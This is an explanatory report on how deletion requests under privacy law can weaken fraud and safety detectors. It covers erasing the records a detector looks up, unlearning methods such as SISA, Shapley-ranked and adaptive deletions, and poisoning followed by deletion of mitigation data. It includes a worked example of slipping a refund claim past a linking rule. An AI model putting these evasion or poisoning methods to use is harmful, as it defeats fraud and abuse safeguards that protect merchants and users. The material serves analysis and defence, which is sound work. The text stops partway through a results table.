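# Deletion Requests Used to Weaken Fraud, Abuse and AI Safety Detectors

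## How a deletion request can reach a detector

A deletion right lets a person require an organisation to erase the personal data it holds about them. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls this the right to erasure, and the California Consumer Privacy Act gives Californians a similar right. A person sends a deletion request to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. European controllers normally have one month to answer, and up to two more if requests are complex or numerous, according to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. A controller that has shared the data must also tell the recipients about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Both European and Californian law contain exemptions that allow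 organisations to keep data despite a request, and some of these concern fraud and security.

A detector is any system that flags fraud, abuse, intrusion or misuse. Banks use detectors to check card payments, and marketplaces use them to check new seller accounts. AI companies use detectors called safety classifiers to check the prompts they receive and the answers their models give. Some detectors consist of fixed rules or lists of known bad accounts, but many also use a trained model. To build the model, engineers collect past cases, describe each by measurements such as the amount paid or the age of the account, and label it fraudulent or legitimate, often based on a customer complaint or a human reviewer's decision. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores fit the labels. The detector scores each new case, and if the score is above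 a threshold, the operator blocks the payment or sends the account to a reviewer. An attacker wants bad cases to score below that threshold.

### Three places where one person's data sits

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells organisations that deletion and other data rights apply separately at different stages of an AI system. ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* distinguishes data in the training set, data used to make a prediction (along with the prediction itself), and data that the model may contain. For a detector, that means:

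- records that the detector looks up when it scores a case, such as account history, block lists and links between accounts that share a card or a device;
- training examples with their labels;
- the trained weights.

Suppose a marketplace banned a seller last year for collecting payments and shipping nothing, and the seller now asks it to delete their data. The marketplace has no exemption to rely on, or doesn't notice that it has one, and complies in full.

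A deletion request first removes the records the detector looks up, which affects detection immediately. These records include the ban, the complaints, and the note that the account shared a bank card with two others. They also include the stored risk score, since a prediction about a person is usually personal data too. If the same person registers again a week later, the detector finds no match.

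The training examples are harder to find because engineers usually strip out names and contact details and condense a transaction history into summary figures. The ICO, the UK regulator, still counts the result as personal data if the pattern singles a person out, and the seller could help the marketplace identify the examples by supplying a list of past sales. A controller that can show it is unable to identify the person may say so and take no further action. If the marketplace does find the seller's forty fraudulent sales in the training set and deletes them, the model in service keeps the same weights and gives the same scores. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020), an early paper on unlearning algorithms, notes that deleting a user's data from a database may keep it out of future models but does not remove its influence on existing ones. European-style data protection law does not automatically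 require more than deleting the examples. In the ICO's view, an organisation that erases training data does not have to erase every model built on it, unless the model itself contains the data or allows someone to infer it.

Nobody can simply subtract the forty sales from the detector's weights, because training proceeds by many small updates, each dependent on all the earlier ones, so one example's contribution spreads through everything that follows. Some detectors instead keep training examples in the model itself. A nearest-neighbour detector classifies a new case by comparing it with the most similar stored examples, so deleting an example changes its behaviour at once. A support vector machine keeps a few of its training examples, and erasing one of those may require retraining.

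For most other models, the deletion affects the weights only when the marketplace next trains from scratch on the remaining data. If engineers instead start from the old weights and train on new data, the seller's data still influences the model. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes such continually updated models as a branching chain in which each version depends on its predecessors and so, implicitly, on all earlier training data.

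### Making a trained model forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The data to remove is the forget set, and what stays is the retain set. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, started from a real request: an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn. Researchers had by then trained thousands of classifiers on those records. The definition that Ginart and colleagues proposed is still in use, and Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, adopt it for their study of how requesters can influence a model:

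$$A(D \setminus \{x\}) =_d R(D, A(D), x)$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $x$ is the example to delete and $A$ is the learning algorithm, so $A(D)$ is the model in service. The unlearning procedure $R$ takes the training set, the current model and $x$, and returns a new model. The sign $=_d$ means "equal in distribution". Training typically starts from random weights and reads the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models, and comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model proves little. The definition therefore requires the models that $R$ might return, and their probabilities, to match those from training without $x$. A procedure that meets this requirement performs exact unlearning.

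The definition does not guarantee accuracy. If $x$ was one of a handful of examples of a rare scam, a perfectly unlearned detector will miss that scam as often as a detector trained without $x$. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) notes that even full retraining loses accuracy when too many examples are deleted, or when the deleted examples are especially typical of their class.

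Full retraining satisfies the definition trivially, since it runs $A$ on the remaining data. Lawyers and regulators also trust this method most. But large models could already take weeks to train in 2019, and a controller with a steady stream of requests would have to keep starting over.

Bourtoule and colleagues tried to make retraining faster by limiting how far each example's influence can spread. In their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), engineers split the training set into shards and train a separate model on each in isolation. To classify a new case, the system takes a vote among the models. When a deletion request arrives, only the model trained on the deleted example needs retraining. Engineers save more time by dividing each shard into slices, adding them to training one at a time, and saving a copy of the weights before each addition. Retraining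 can then restart from the last copy that predates the deleted example. With $S$ shards and $R$ slices per shard, the best possible speed-up for a single request is $(R+1)S/2$, or 510 times for the 20 shards and 50 slices in the main experiments.

The measured speedups were far smaller, because a batch of requests touches many shards at once. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, SISA handled 8 requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder image task with a thousand classes, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and top-five accuracy (how often the true label was among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data cut that loss to about two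 points.

Sharding stops helping once requests outnumber shards by about three to one, so a coordinated group could cancel its benefit in a 20-shard system by sending sixty requests. Slicing doesn't help with decision trees, which are common in fraud detection, because a tree has to be rebuilt from the start when its data changes. Cianfarani and Cohen cite a proof by Gupta and colleagues that SISA's guarantee fails against an adaptive requester, who chooses each deletion after seeing how earlier ones changed the model.

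Approximate unlearning edits the existing weights instead of retraining the model. One early design takes a single step away from the deleted example, then adds random noise to mask any remaining influence. Because the result only has to resemble a retrained model, this takes much less computation but is much harder to verify. Grasshoff and colleagues note that traces of the deleted data can remain, that there is no standard way to verify removal, and that accuracy can deteriorate exponentially as deletions accumulate. Existing theory mostly covers models with few parameters and well-behaved training objectives, and the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) concludes that the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods "remain poorly understood".

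### What organisations do with requests today

Unlearning on request is still mostly a research subject. Cianfarani and Cohen, writing in October 2026, say the methods are not yet suitable for large-scale deployments, and Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) reached the same conclusion in April. Divija Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, describes the usual practice in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, an article for a privacy professionals' association. Teams delete the source data wherever they store it, exclude the person's data from all future training runs, and leave existing models alone. Kota defends this as the honest approach but concedes that no enforcement case has tested it.

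Regulators have partly accepted the argument that retraining costs too much. Generative AI developers told the ICO, the UK regulator, that retraining to remove one person's influence was impractical and that filtering the model's output should be enough, according to its *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. In October 2026 the ICO acknowledged that current training practices for foundation models make compliance technically difficult and said it was raising the matter with the government, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. CNIL says that if a public figure asks a language model's developer for erasure, the developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much, but may have to grant such a request later as techniques improve. Juliussen and colleagues, quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, argue that Article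 17 already supports a demand for full retraining.

Most of this concerns very large models, but deletions can still reach a detector's weights. A fraud model trained on rows of transactions is far easier to rebuild, and operators have reason to rebuild it regularly because fraud changes. If they train from scratch each time, the practice that Kota describes amounts to exact unlearning with a delay, because the next model is trained without the deleted examples. CNIL expressly allows controllers to handle several requests together in a periodic retraining. For some attacks, though not all, an attacker can therefore rely on scheduled retraining instead of waiting for unlearning technology to mature.

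### The threat model and four routes

The requester is whoever chooses which data to delete and in what order, whether one person or a coordinated group. Cianfarani and Cohen give the requester a budget of $k$ deletions and measure success as

$$g(\theta^k) - g(\theta^0)$$

where $\theta^0$ is the original model, $\theta^k$ is the model after $k$ deletions, and $g$ measures how badly a model performs. They set $g$ to the overall error rate, so their attacker wants general failure. A fraudster would more likely care about one particular scheme, and then $g$ would be the share of those cases that the detector misses.

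*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers by role and knowledge as well as by goal. An attacker may supply training data, request deletions, query the model, or do all of these. Knowledge ranges from black-box access, where the attacker has no inside information and can at most query the model, to white-box access, where the attacker knows the weights, the algorithms and the data. The table applies these distinctions to detectors. Its last column covers the simplest check a controller can make, which is whether the data in the request matches data the controller holds.

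| Route | What the attacker wants | What data they own | What they can see of the model | Does a matching check stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing records | Misses on chosen cases, mainly their own | Real account history, list entries, links | Nothing needed | No |
| Choosing which true data to delete | General failure or chosen misses | Real training examples, often from many people | Anything from nothing to each updated version | No |
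| Submitting altered data | General failure; chosen misses if they also know some training data | Possibly nothing from the training set | At least its answers to queries | Yes |
| Planting data to delete later | Usually chosen misses | Examples they put in the training set beforehand | Varies from its answers alone to full access | No |

Erasing records involves no machine learning and works as soon as the controller deletes the rows. The banned seller has already used this route.

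Someone can weaken a detector through genuine requests to delete genuine data by choosing the examples whose loss harms the model most. Coordination matters because one person rarely owns enough of a training set to make a difference. Fully retraining the model doesn't prevent this, since the harm comes from the missing data. Cianfarani and Cohen assume full retraining in their theoretical analysis to separate the effect of the requests from flaws in the unlearning method.

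An attacker can also ask the controller to unlearn an altered example that was never in the training set, typically a real one with small, calculated changes. An approximate unlearning method that uses the submitted copy without checking it then moves the weights in a direction the attacker chose. This can cause over-unlearning, in which the model loses abilities that did not depend on the data the requester was entitled to remove. Liu and colleagues call these "direct" attacks because they need no preparation before training. They fail if the controller instead retrains on its own stored records, minus those that match the request, because the altered example matches none of them.

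Planting data takes the most preparation and begins with poisoning, which means placing data in a training set to change the model's later behaviour. The attacker contributes both the poison, $D_p$, and what Liu and colleagues call mitigation data, $D_m$, which cancels the poison's effect so that the model passes its tests. With the clean data $D_c$, the training set is $D_c \cup D_p \cup D_m$. Later the attacker asks for the deletion of $D_m$ only. The controller finds every item in its records and removes it as asked. Exact unlearning then produces a model trained on $D_c \cup D_p$, in which the poison is active.

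## Erasing the records that a detector looks up

The banned seller was able to start over just by having the marketplace erase old records. Payment, identity and compliance firms described several versions of this method in 2018, as the GDPR took effect.

### Disputed orders, repeat applications and closed accounts

If a buyer tells their bank that they don't recognise a card payment, the bank can reverse it, which is called a chargeback. The merchant can contest the chargeback with evidence that the buyer placed the order and received the goods. Mual (2018) posted an article from Ethoca, a firm that sells dispute-handling services, on the payments news site The Paypers. In the article's hypothetical scenario, a buyer receives an order, phones the merchant to request erasure of their data, and then disputes the payment. The merchant no longer has enough evidence and loses, and the buyer does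 the same at other shops.

Erasure could also weaken the merchant's defences against later orders. PYMNTS's *GDPR & PSD2*, a report on an Ethoca webinar held about a month before the GDPR took effect, gives the example of an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A merchant that has erased the IP address behind a bad order can't put it on a block list.

Payment providers leave much of this decision to the merchant. Solidgate warns merchants that once it deletes all of a customer's data at their request, it can no longer help with that customer's refunds and chargebacks. Adyen's *Data Protection API* describes a tool that deletes a shopper's data one payment at a time. The tool stops if the shopper still has a recurring payment, unless the merchant overrides it. The documentation lists no similar check for disputes.

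However, a merchant that erased everything would often break accounting law. Boozt, a Swedish online fashion retailer, told the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection that it had to keep invoices and order histories, with names and addresses, for seven years. The authority accepted this in its *Final decision pursuant to Article 60 under the General Data Protection Regulation* (January 2024). Such records prove that someone ordered and paid for goods, but they don't necessarily prove delivery or show which device placed the order.

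In BusinessCloud's *‘Right to be forgotten’ puts businesses at risk* (2018), Stephen Watkins of the compliance consultancy fscom describes how a fraudster could fail the identity check for a payment account, have the application erased, and apply again with some key details changed. Normally the provider would treat the change as a warning sign, for instance if the same phone number came back with a different date of birth, but it can't make that comparison without the old application. Watkins says a provider may reasonably keep a database with the bare minimum of information about declined applications and refuse to delete entries from it.

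Regulators have backed controllers in comparable cases. Mantelero's *One-Stop-Shop thematic case digest* (2026), a review of European rulings on erasure, describes a 2021 Swedish decision about a media company that kept a unique identifier for each customer's payment card or account to prevent repeated free trials. A person asked the company to erase their banking information, but the company's interest in preventing fraud prevailed. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies Erasure* includes a controller that refused to erase the data in an application because a consumer protection code required it to keep such records. The controller had set a retention period of six years.

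Watkins also considers a client who launders money through a business, closes the account, and asks for deletion. Full erasure would remove the pattern of deposits and withdrawals that an investigator might need, and the business would have no history to check if the client returned. This request should almost always fail, because anti-money-laundering law requires many businesses to keep these records. Watkins says British rules require these businesses to keep customer records for at least five years after the relationship ends. A Danish gambling order on Retsinformation, the state's legislation database, sets the same minimum for players' identity records.

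The Danish regulator investigated how six online casinos handle erasure requests. Three had refused more than half of the requests they received in each year from 2022 to 2024. *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), records that the regulator considered the refusals justified overall and had expected many refusals because of the retention duties. The sample was tiny, though, as four of the casinos received between one and ten requests in 2024 and one received none.

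A fraudster might also erase someone else's history. Johnny Ayers, co-founder of the identity-checking firm Socure, told PYMNTS in 2018 that criminals could have a legitimate customer's data deleted before using that customer's stolen identity. Detectors often compare a new transaction with the customer's past behaviour, such as their usual device or spending. Without that record, an impostor doesn't stand out. The criminal must pass as the customer twice, when requesting the erasure and again when committing the fraud.

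### What a refund rule sees

Suppose a shop wants to catch people who repeatedly claim refunds for goods they say never arrived. The numbers in this example are invented. For each new claim, the shop's software counts the claims from the past 90 days on that account and every account connected to it. Two accounts are connected if they share a device or a delivery address, or if a chain of other accounts joins them. If the count reaches three, the software flags the claim for a human reviewer.

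One person runs three accounts:

- Account A uses phone 1 and an address in Oak Street. It claims a refund on day 10.
- Account B uses phone 1 and an address in Mill Lane. It claims a refund on day 40.
- Account C uses phone 2 and the same address in Mill Lane. It claims a refund on day 70.

The person asks the shop to erase one account, and the shop erases it on day 60. The table shows the result when account C makes its claim on day 70.

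| What the shop erased | Accounts still connected to C | Claims counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A and B | 3 | Flagged |
| Account A | B | 2 | Not flagged |
| Account B | None | 1 | Not flagged |
| Account B, except its claim date and hashed codes for its phone and address | A and B | 3 | Flagged |

(A hashed code is a scrambled version of an identifier that still matches when the same phone or address turns up again.)

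Either erasure gets the claim on day 70 past the rule, but erasing account B does more damage because only B shared something with both of the other accounts. Account A's claim and its link to phone 1 are still in the database, but nothing connects them to account C any more. The person can now make a second claim from C without reaching the threshold. If the shop had erased A instead, the next claim would have been the third and the software would have flagged it.

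A new account can reconnect the surviving records. If the person opens account D on phone 1 and has goods sent to Mill Lane, D matches A through the phone and C through the address. A refund claim from D on day 80 would then be the third in the connected group. To stay hidden, the person has to stop using the phone and address still on record for A and C.

The gain from erasure also depends on how long a record counts under the rule. Account A's claim would have dropped out of the 90-day count on day 100 anyway. If a person requests erasure on the day of a claim and the shop takes a month to act, the claim disappears only about 60 days early. Erasing a ban with no expiry date gains the person much more, because the ban would not lapse on its own.

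Commercial fraud tools can hold several copies of the same history, and a deletion may not reach them all. Microsoft's *Compliance overview* describes how deletion worked in Dynamics 365 Fraud Protection, which Microsoft stopped supporting in February 2026. To delete a person's transactions, a merchant entered the user ID it had submitted them under. Without the right ID, the data could be found only with great difficulty. In the refund example, a request that named only account B's ID would therefore leave the records for A and C in place.

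The Microsoft tool also pseudonymised transactions (replaced direct identifiers with codes) and added them to a shared fraud network, where nobody could then view, export or delete them. Microsoft might also keep totals that had included the deleted transactions. Part of a fraudster's history could therefore remain in the network after the merchant had lost its own copy.

Deletion also changed the merchant's recent reports. Microsoft gives the example of a customer with two transactions in the last month and one from five months ago. After the customer has all three deleted, a report covering the past four months might show no transactions for the last month, while older reports do not change. If the deleted transactions were fraudulent, the merchant's recent figures could understate fraud.

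### Evidence from real cases

The warnings from 2018 are all hypothetical. The Ethoca article calls its scenario a "potential" misuse, and in the webinar its chief marketing officer expected cardholders to abuse erasure as they already abused disputes. None of the firms named a fraudster who had done it. Ethoca and Socure also had a commercial interest in presenting erasure as dangerous, because Ethoca's services depend on merchants and banks sharing transaction details, and Socure built its identity checks on data from hundreds of sources. Watkins sold compliance advice, and his examples mainly served to show when a firm should refuse an erasure request.

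European regulators' decisions offer a better test because they involve real requests. Mantelero reviewed 551 of their cross-border decisions on the right to erasure, from 2018 to January 2026. The resulting digest includes people who used the right for purposes other than privacy. One author wanted a website to remove the page about an old book, and others wanted to stop unwanted packages or get flight data taken down. Mantelero calls this "instrumental" use and warns that some requesters are "weaponising" the GDPR through persistent complaints without evidence. The digest, which covers only the most relevant cases, describes none in which a fraudster erased records to escape detection.

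That is weak evidence that it never happens. These decisions mostly begin with a complaint, and a fraudster whose request succeeded has no reason to complain. The controller may not notice either, because it has deleted the records that would reveal the connection when the person returns. Any trace would more likely turn up in a police file, a court case or a merchant's own investigation. The route is technically simple and plausible, but nobody can estimate how often fraudsters use it.

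In the closest real case, Boozt had blocked a shopper from buying because, it said, she made an abnormally large number of complaints about product quality. Nobody had shown her conduct to be criminal. When she asked for erasure in November 2019, Boozt wrongly told her that it had deleted everything, then told her a week later that she was still blocked. It had kept her name, email address, phone number and postal address to recognise her if she tried to order again. It had also kept the order and return history behind the block, and intended to hold this information for three years after her last refused order.

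The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection agreed that Boozt had a legitimate interest in preventing misuse and needed the data to do so. But it ruled against the company because the shopper could not reasonably have expected this use of her data from Boozt's terms. Boozt also had not shown that it had properly considered milder measures, such as charging her for returns. The regulator ordered Boozt to stop using the data to prevent misuse, but let it keep her order history for accounting and the records it needed to handle her complaints and defend legal claims. A company can therefore be allowed to keep a record that its detector cannot legally use.

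The decision covers one shopper, and the regulator took no position on such blocks in general. The company might have been able to keep this block if its terms had been clearer. Still, the case shows that a person can use a deletion request to remove an entry from a working block list, even after the company has refused. The process took more than four years, so a formal complaint would be a poor tool for most fraudsters, who would do better with a company that deletes the data straight away.

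### Deletion without checking

A controller can lawfully refuse many of these requests, in whole or in part, so the route works mainly where staff or software delete data without checking whether they should. According to Julie Fergerson of Ethoca, quoted by PYMNTS, some merchants in 2018 intended to keep order data until the 180-day period for chargebacks had passed, and others intended to move it to storage that only fraud and chargeback teams could open. A third group planned to delete data on request and accept the losses as a cost of doing business. Only this third group would be fully exposed to the order-and-dispute scenario.

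In a more recent survey, 32 European data protection authorities received replies from 764 controllers. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that seventeen of the authorities were concerned about missing, incomplete or outdated procedures for handling requests. Staff generally lacked specific training and could overlook a legal exception or recognise it too late. Most of the controllers had received no requests in the previous two years, so their employees had little chance to learn from experience.

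Controllers also made mistakes that favoured keeping data. Some treated exceptions as automatic and refused requests without examining the individual case. Others closed a person's account but kept the data in their internal systems, and considered the request fulfilled. Controllers either rarely refused requests or refused more than half of them. Larger organisations tended to have more formal procedures, which suggests that a fraudster would be more likely to succeed with a small merchant than with a bank.

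Automatic deletion can remove the check altogether. The Bulgarian regulator praised a system that deletes a user's profile and data immediately, with no further action by anyone, and keeps an automatic record as proof. If the same system holds the fraud team's notes, it could delete those too. Boozt's automatic erasure deleted the company's own evidence that it had carried out the shopper's request. Mantelero recommends leaving the final decision to a human in most cases, but suggests that controllers could fully automate the simplest ones, such as erasure after a customer ends a contract. A request from a money launderer who has just closed an account would look like one of these simple cases.

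## Choosing which genuine data to delete

Suppose a controller handles a deletion request without mistakes. It confirms the requester's identity, checks that their data is in the training set, finds no applicable exemption, and retrains the detector from scratch on the remaining data. The requester can then increase the harm only by choosing carefully which data to delete.

### A model of the requester

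Cianfarani and Cohen describe deletion as a series of rounds. In round $t$ the requester names one training example, $u^t$, and the controller deletes it and produces an updated model, $\theta^t$. The requester is a function that picks the next example from the training set $D$ and everything that has happened so far:

$$u^t = \mathrm{Req}(D, \theta^0, u^1, \theta^1, \ldots, u^{t-1}, \theta^{t-1})$$

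The goal, as before, is to raise the model's overall error rate.

A fixed requester, unlike an adaptive one, decides the whole order of deletions after seeing only the original model. Cianfarani and Cohen also distinguish collective requesters, who know the full training set, from individual ones, who score each example using only that example and the models they have seen. This distinction depends more on what requesters know than on how many there are, so one person with a stolen copy of the training set counts as a collective requester, while fifty fraudsters who never share information do not.

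The theory uses a deliberately simple learning task. Every case belongs to one of several kinds, and all cases of a kind have the same label. The best learning algorithm memorises the label of each kind that appears in the training set and picks a label at random for any other kind. Because one example is enough to learn a kind's label, deleting examples of that kind has no effect until none are left. If a kind makes up a share $p_i$ of future cases, deleting all its examples raises the error rate by $p_i/2$, because a random label is right half the time.

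Choosing what to delete is then a knapsack problem, which means packing the most valuable load into a bag of limited capacity. The capacity is the number of deletions allowed. Each item is one kind of example, its weight is the number of training examples of that kind, and its value is that kind's share of future cases. In an invented example, a requester has 100 deletions and can choose among three scams. Scam A has 90 training examples and makes up 6% of future cases, scam B has 50 and makes up 4%, and scam C has 45 and makes up 3%. Deleting all of A's examples raises the error rate by 3 percentage points, while deleting all of B's and C's takes 95 deletions and raises it by 3.5 points.

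An individual requester can't do this calculation, because they know roughly how common each scam is but not how many examples the controller holds. Cianfarani and Cohen calculate the effect of not knowing these counts in a case with two kinds, each making up half of all cases, where the requester can delete up to half the expected training set. Each kind has about an even chance of being small enough to delete completely. A collective requester checks the counts and fails only when both kinds are too large, so they succeed three times in four. An individual requester has to guess and succeeds half the time. Each success adds 1/4 to the error rate, so the average gains are 3/16 and 1/8. The ratio between them, called the collectivity gap, approaches 3/2 as the training set grows, so it is at least $3/2 - \varepsilon$ for any positive $\varepsilon$. The true gap could be larger, since Cianfarani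 and Cohen did not look for an upper limit.

Adaptivity helps less in this model. The largest gain found for individual requesters was about 6%, in a case with three kinds. The best collective requester gains nothing from adaptivity under full retraining, whatever the learning task, because the final model depends only on which examples are missing, so someone who knows the whole training set and has unlimited computing power can work out the best deletions in advance.

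### Ranking examples by their Shapley value

Real data doesn't divide neatly into kinds, and finding the best set of deletions is usually impractical. Cianfarani and Cohen therefore rank examples by their Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a team's earnings among its members according to what each contributes. For example $j$ in a training set of $n$ examples, it is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{h(S \cup \{j\}) - h(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

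where $h(S)$ is the test accuracy of a model trained only on the subset $S$. The numerator is the accuracy gained by adding $j$ to $S$. Dividing by the number of subsets of the same size gives an average gain for each size, and the factor $1/n$ then averages over all the sizes. The Shapley requester deletes the examples with the highest values first.

Exact values would require training a model on every possible subset of the training data. Cianfarani and Cohen approximated them with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which makes the calculation fast. They trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They then deleted 9,000 images, or 36% of the training set, in batches of 1,000 and retrained from scratch. The table shows averages over four trials.

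| How the requester chose the 9,000 images | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| No deletions | About 88% |
| At random | 83.2% |
| By Shapley value, ranked once at the start | 81.6% |
| By Shapley value, recalculated as images disappeared | 62.7% |

Random deletion alone caused a drop of more than four points. A fixed Shapley ranking increased the drop by only 1.6 points, but the adaptive version increased it by more than 20. Adapting made almost no difference for two other requesters, one that chose images by how well the model classified them and one that chose them by how easily an attacker could tell that they were in the training set.

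Cianfarani and Cohen suspect that the Shapley requester benefits because it ranks images by their importance to accuracy, which the experiment also measures. Redundant examples may be another reason. In a small case from their paper, a training set has one example of kind A, which makes up a third of future cases, and two examples of kind B, which makes up the rest. All three have a Shapley value of 1/6. A requester with one deletion should choose A, since deleting one copy of B achieves nothing while the other remains. But if a copy of B is deleted, the value of the remaining copy doubles to 1/3. A requester who recalculates will see this and delete that copy next, while one working from the original ranking will not know that its value has changed.

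The 62.7% result therefore shows that recalculating improves the Shapley shortcut, which is consistent with the proof that the best collective requester gains nothing from watching the model. Hiding the updated models would not stop a requester with the training images, who could train their own copies, work out a similar list in private, and submit the whole list at once.

The result depends heavily on the share deleted and on what the requester knew. Few attackers control a third of a training set. The simulated requester could also delete any image, whereas a real one could delete only their own data and their accomplices'. Calculating the values required the full training set. When Cianfarani and Cohen had a requester score each image against a separate sample of similar images, the chosen deletions did worse than random ones, probably because the estimates were too noisy. *How to Protect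 Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) calls an attacker "blind" if they don't know the training set. Most fraudsters would be blind, since they know their own transactions but not those of a bank's other customers.

Deleting one person's data can sometimes reveal someone else's. Suppose a service publishes the median of five payments of £10, £20, £30, £40 and £50, which is £30. The person who paid £50 then has their payment deleted. If the service takes the lower of the two middle values when the count is even, the new median is £20, which is another person's payment. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. They prove that for certain tasks, an attacker who owns only a few examples can reconstruct almost the entire training set by deleting them one at a time, even under perfect retraining. But they designed those tasks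 to make the point, and the attacker sees a new result after every deletion. The proof doesn't show that a fraudster could do the same to a fraud model.

The damage also depends on how the controller unlearns. Cianfarani and Cohen saw much the same pattern with retraining as with relabelling, an approximate method that trains the existing model further with random labels on the deleted images. With SCRUB, which trains the model to match its old behaviour except on the forget set, the fixed Shapley requester did not appear to reduce accuracy after 9,000 deletions, and the adaptive one reduced it far less than under retraining. SCRUB therefore looks like a defence, but the result also suggests that the model kept some of what it had learned from the deleted images, because a model that had never used them would have been much less accurate.

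Cianfarani and Cohen present these experiments as a proof of concept. They used one network and one image benchmark with equally common classes, and measured overall accuracy. They did not account for how a controller might respond, such as by collecting new data to replace what it deleted.

### How adaptive requests break unlearning guarantees

Full retraining makes new random choices each time, but methods that need less computation often keep some of the choices from the original training, and an adaptive requester can exploit them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on SISA, which trains separate models on separate shards of the data. SISA assigns examples to shards at random, and its guarantee of exact unlearning assumes that deletion requests are independent of that assignment. This assumption fails when requesters choose deletions based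 on the model's outputs, because those outputs carry information about which shard each example is in.

In the simplest case, the training set has exactly two copies of every example, divided at random among three shards. Each shard's model gives the right label for examples it was trained on and a blank for all others, and the majority output is the final answer. If the two copies of an example land in different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the examples, two of the three models give the right label and the answer is correct. If both copies land in the same shard, only one model gives the right label, and the other two outvote it with blanks.

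A requester now deletes every example that the system gets right. Only pairs that share a shard remain, so the system gets every remaining example wrong. Retraining from scratch would reassign these examples to shards, and the retrained system would again get about two thirds of them right. The requester needs only the system's answers, and SISA follows its procedure correctly throughout.

Gupta and colleagues also tested neural networks on CIFAR-10 and two other image benchmarks, with two or six shards. This time the requester could see each shard's model. Networks tend to be overconfident about images they were trained on, so the requester guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it. The requester then deleted only the images that seemed to belong to half of the shards. If SISA matched full retraining, the targeted shards' models would be less accurate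 than the rest in about half of all runs. They were less accurate more often, so SISA had not reproduced retraining. Adding a modest amount of noise during training removed the detectable difference but reduced accuracy.

Methods that use no randomness, or that draw it only after a request arrives, don't have this weakness. The attack therefore gives a requester more power against some low-compute unlearning methods, but not against actually retraining the model without the deleted data.

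A controller can't treat every adaptive deletion request as hostile. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) gives an example in which security researchers publish a privacy attack that exposes members of a minority group, and people in that group then ask for their data to be deleted.

### Data strikes

Research on data strikes, in which users withhold or delete their data to put pressure on a company, offers evidence about what happens when many people delete their data at once. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against film recommendation systems by removing users' ratings and retraining. They measured how much this reduced the advantage of personalised recommendations over a simple ranking of films by average rating.

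When a random 30% of users went on strike, the system lost 50.2% of the benefit of personalisation on a dataset of 1 million ratings and 37.0% on one of 20 million. On the smaller dataset, a strike by 37.5% of users returned accuracy to the level of an algorithm from 1999. The absolute loss was small, because personalisation had added only 1.4 points to the share of well-liked films that the system found on that dataset. The 30% strike reduced that share from 77.4% to 76.7%.

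Much of the loss also fell on the strikers, because the system no longer had any history to base their recommendations on. That loss resembles the effect of erasing records that a detector looks up. The effect on everyone else is a better guide to what missing training data does, and it was smaller. Users who kept their data lost 25.4% of the benefit on the smaller dataset and 4.2% on the larger one, where the remaining ratings contained many of the same patterns. On the larger dataset, 77% of users had to strike before the others lost as much as on the smaller one.

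A strike by similar people had a more concentrated effect. Vincent and colleagues removed the ratings of half the users under 18, and recommendations for the other half got worse by 0.27%, about nine times the loss for older users. The ratio was about seven for horror fans but close to one for men. When half the artists went on strike, recommendations for the remaining artists improved slightly. Groups with unusual tastes tended to have higher ratios, although a few extreme groups may explain this.

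*Data Leverage* (2020) discusses strikes that use European and Californian deletion rights, and suggests that strikers could target only one genre of film. A fraud ring would want similarly targeted deletions, since its members' data resembles the data from their future frauds.

### How few examples decide a single case

A requester who wants one particular mistake may need far fewer deletions. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make a network misclassify a given CIFAR-10 test image. They trained many networks on random subsets of the 50,000 training images and, for each test image, fitted a formula that predicts the result from which training images were used. They then removed the images with the most weight in the formula and retrained to check whether the network misclassified the test image.

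Removing 250 or fewer training images was enough to change the result for about half of the 300 test images studied. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, or 0.08% of the training set. Mislabelling images was more effective than removing them, since mislabelling 35 training images changed the result for half of the test images. A person with a deletion right can only remove data, which is the less effective method.

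Each deletion set worked for one chosen image. A fraudster would want a set that covers a series of payments, and would also need to own the examples in it.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, ran a similar test on text datasets, including a hate speech dataset with 9,632 training examples, 11% of them hateful. They used two simple models, one based on word counts and the other on text features from the language model BERT. Their method estimates how much each training example affects one prediction and adds up the largest effects until removing those examples should change the prediction. It then tries to find a smaller set to remove.

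| Hate speech results | Word counts | BERT features |
|---|---|---|
| Test posts for which the method found a set | 67% | 53% |
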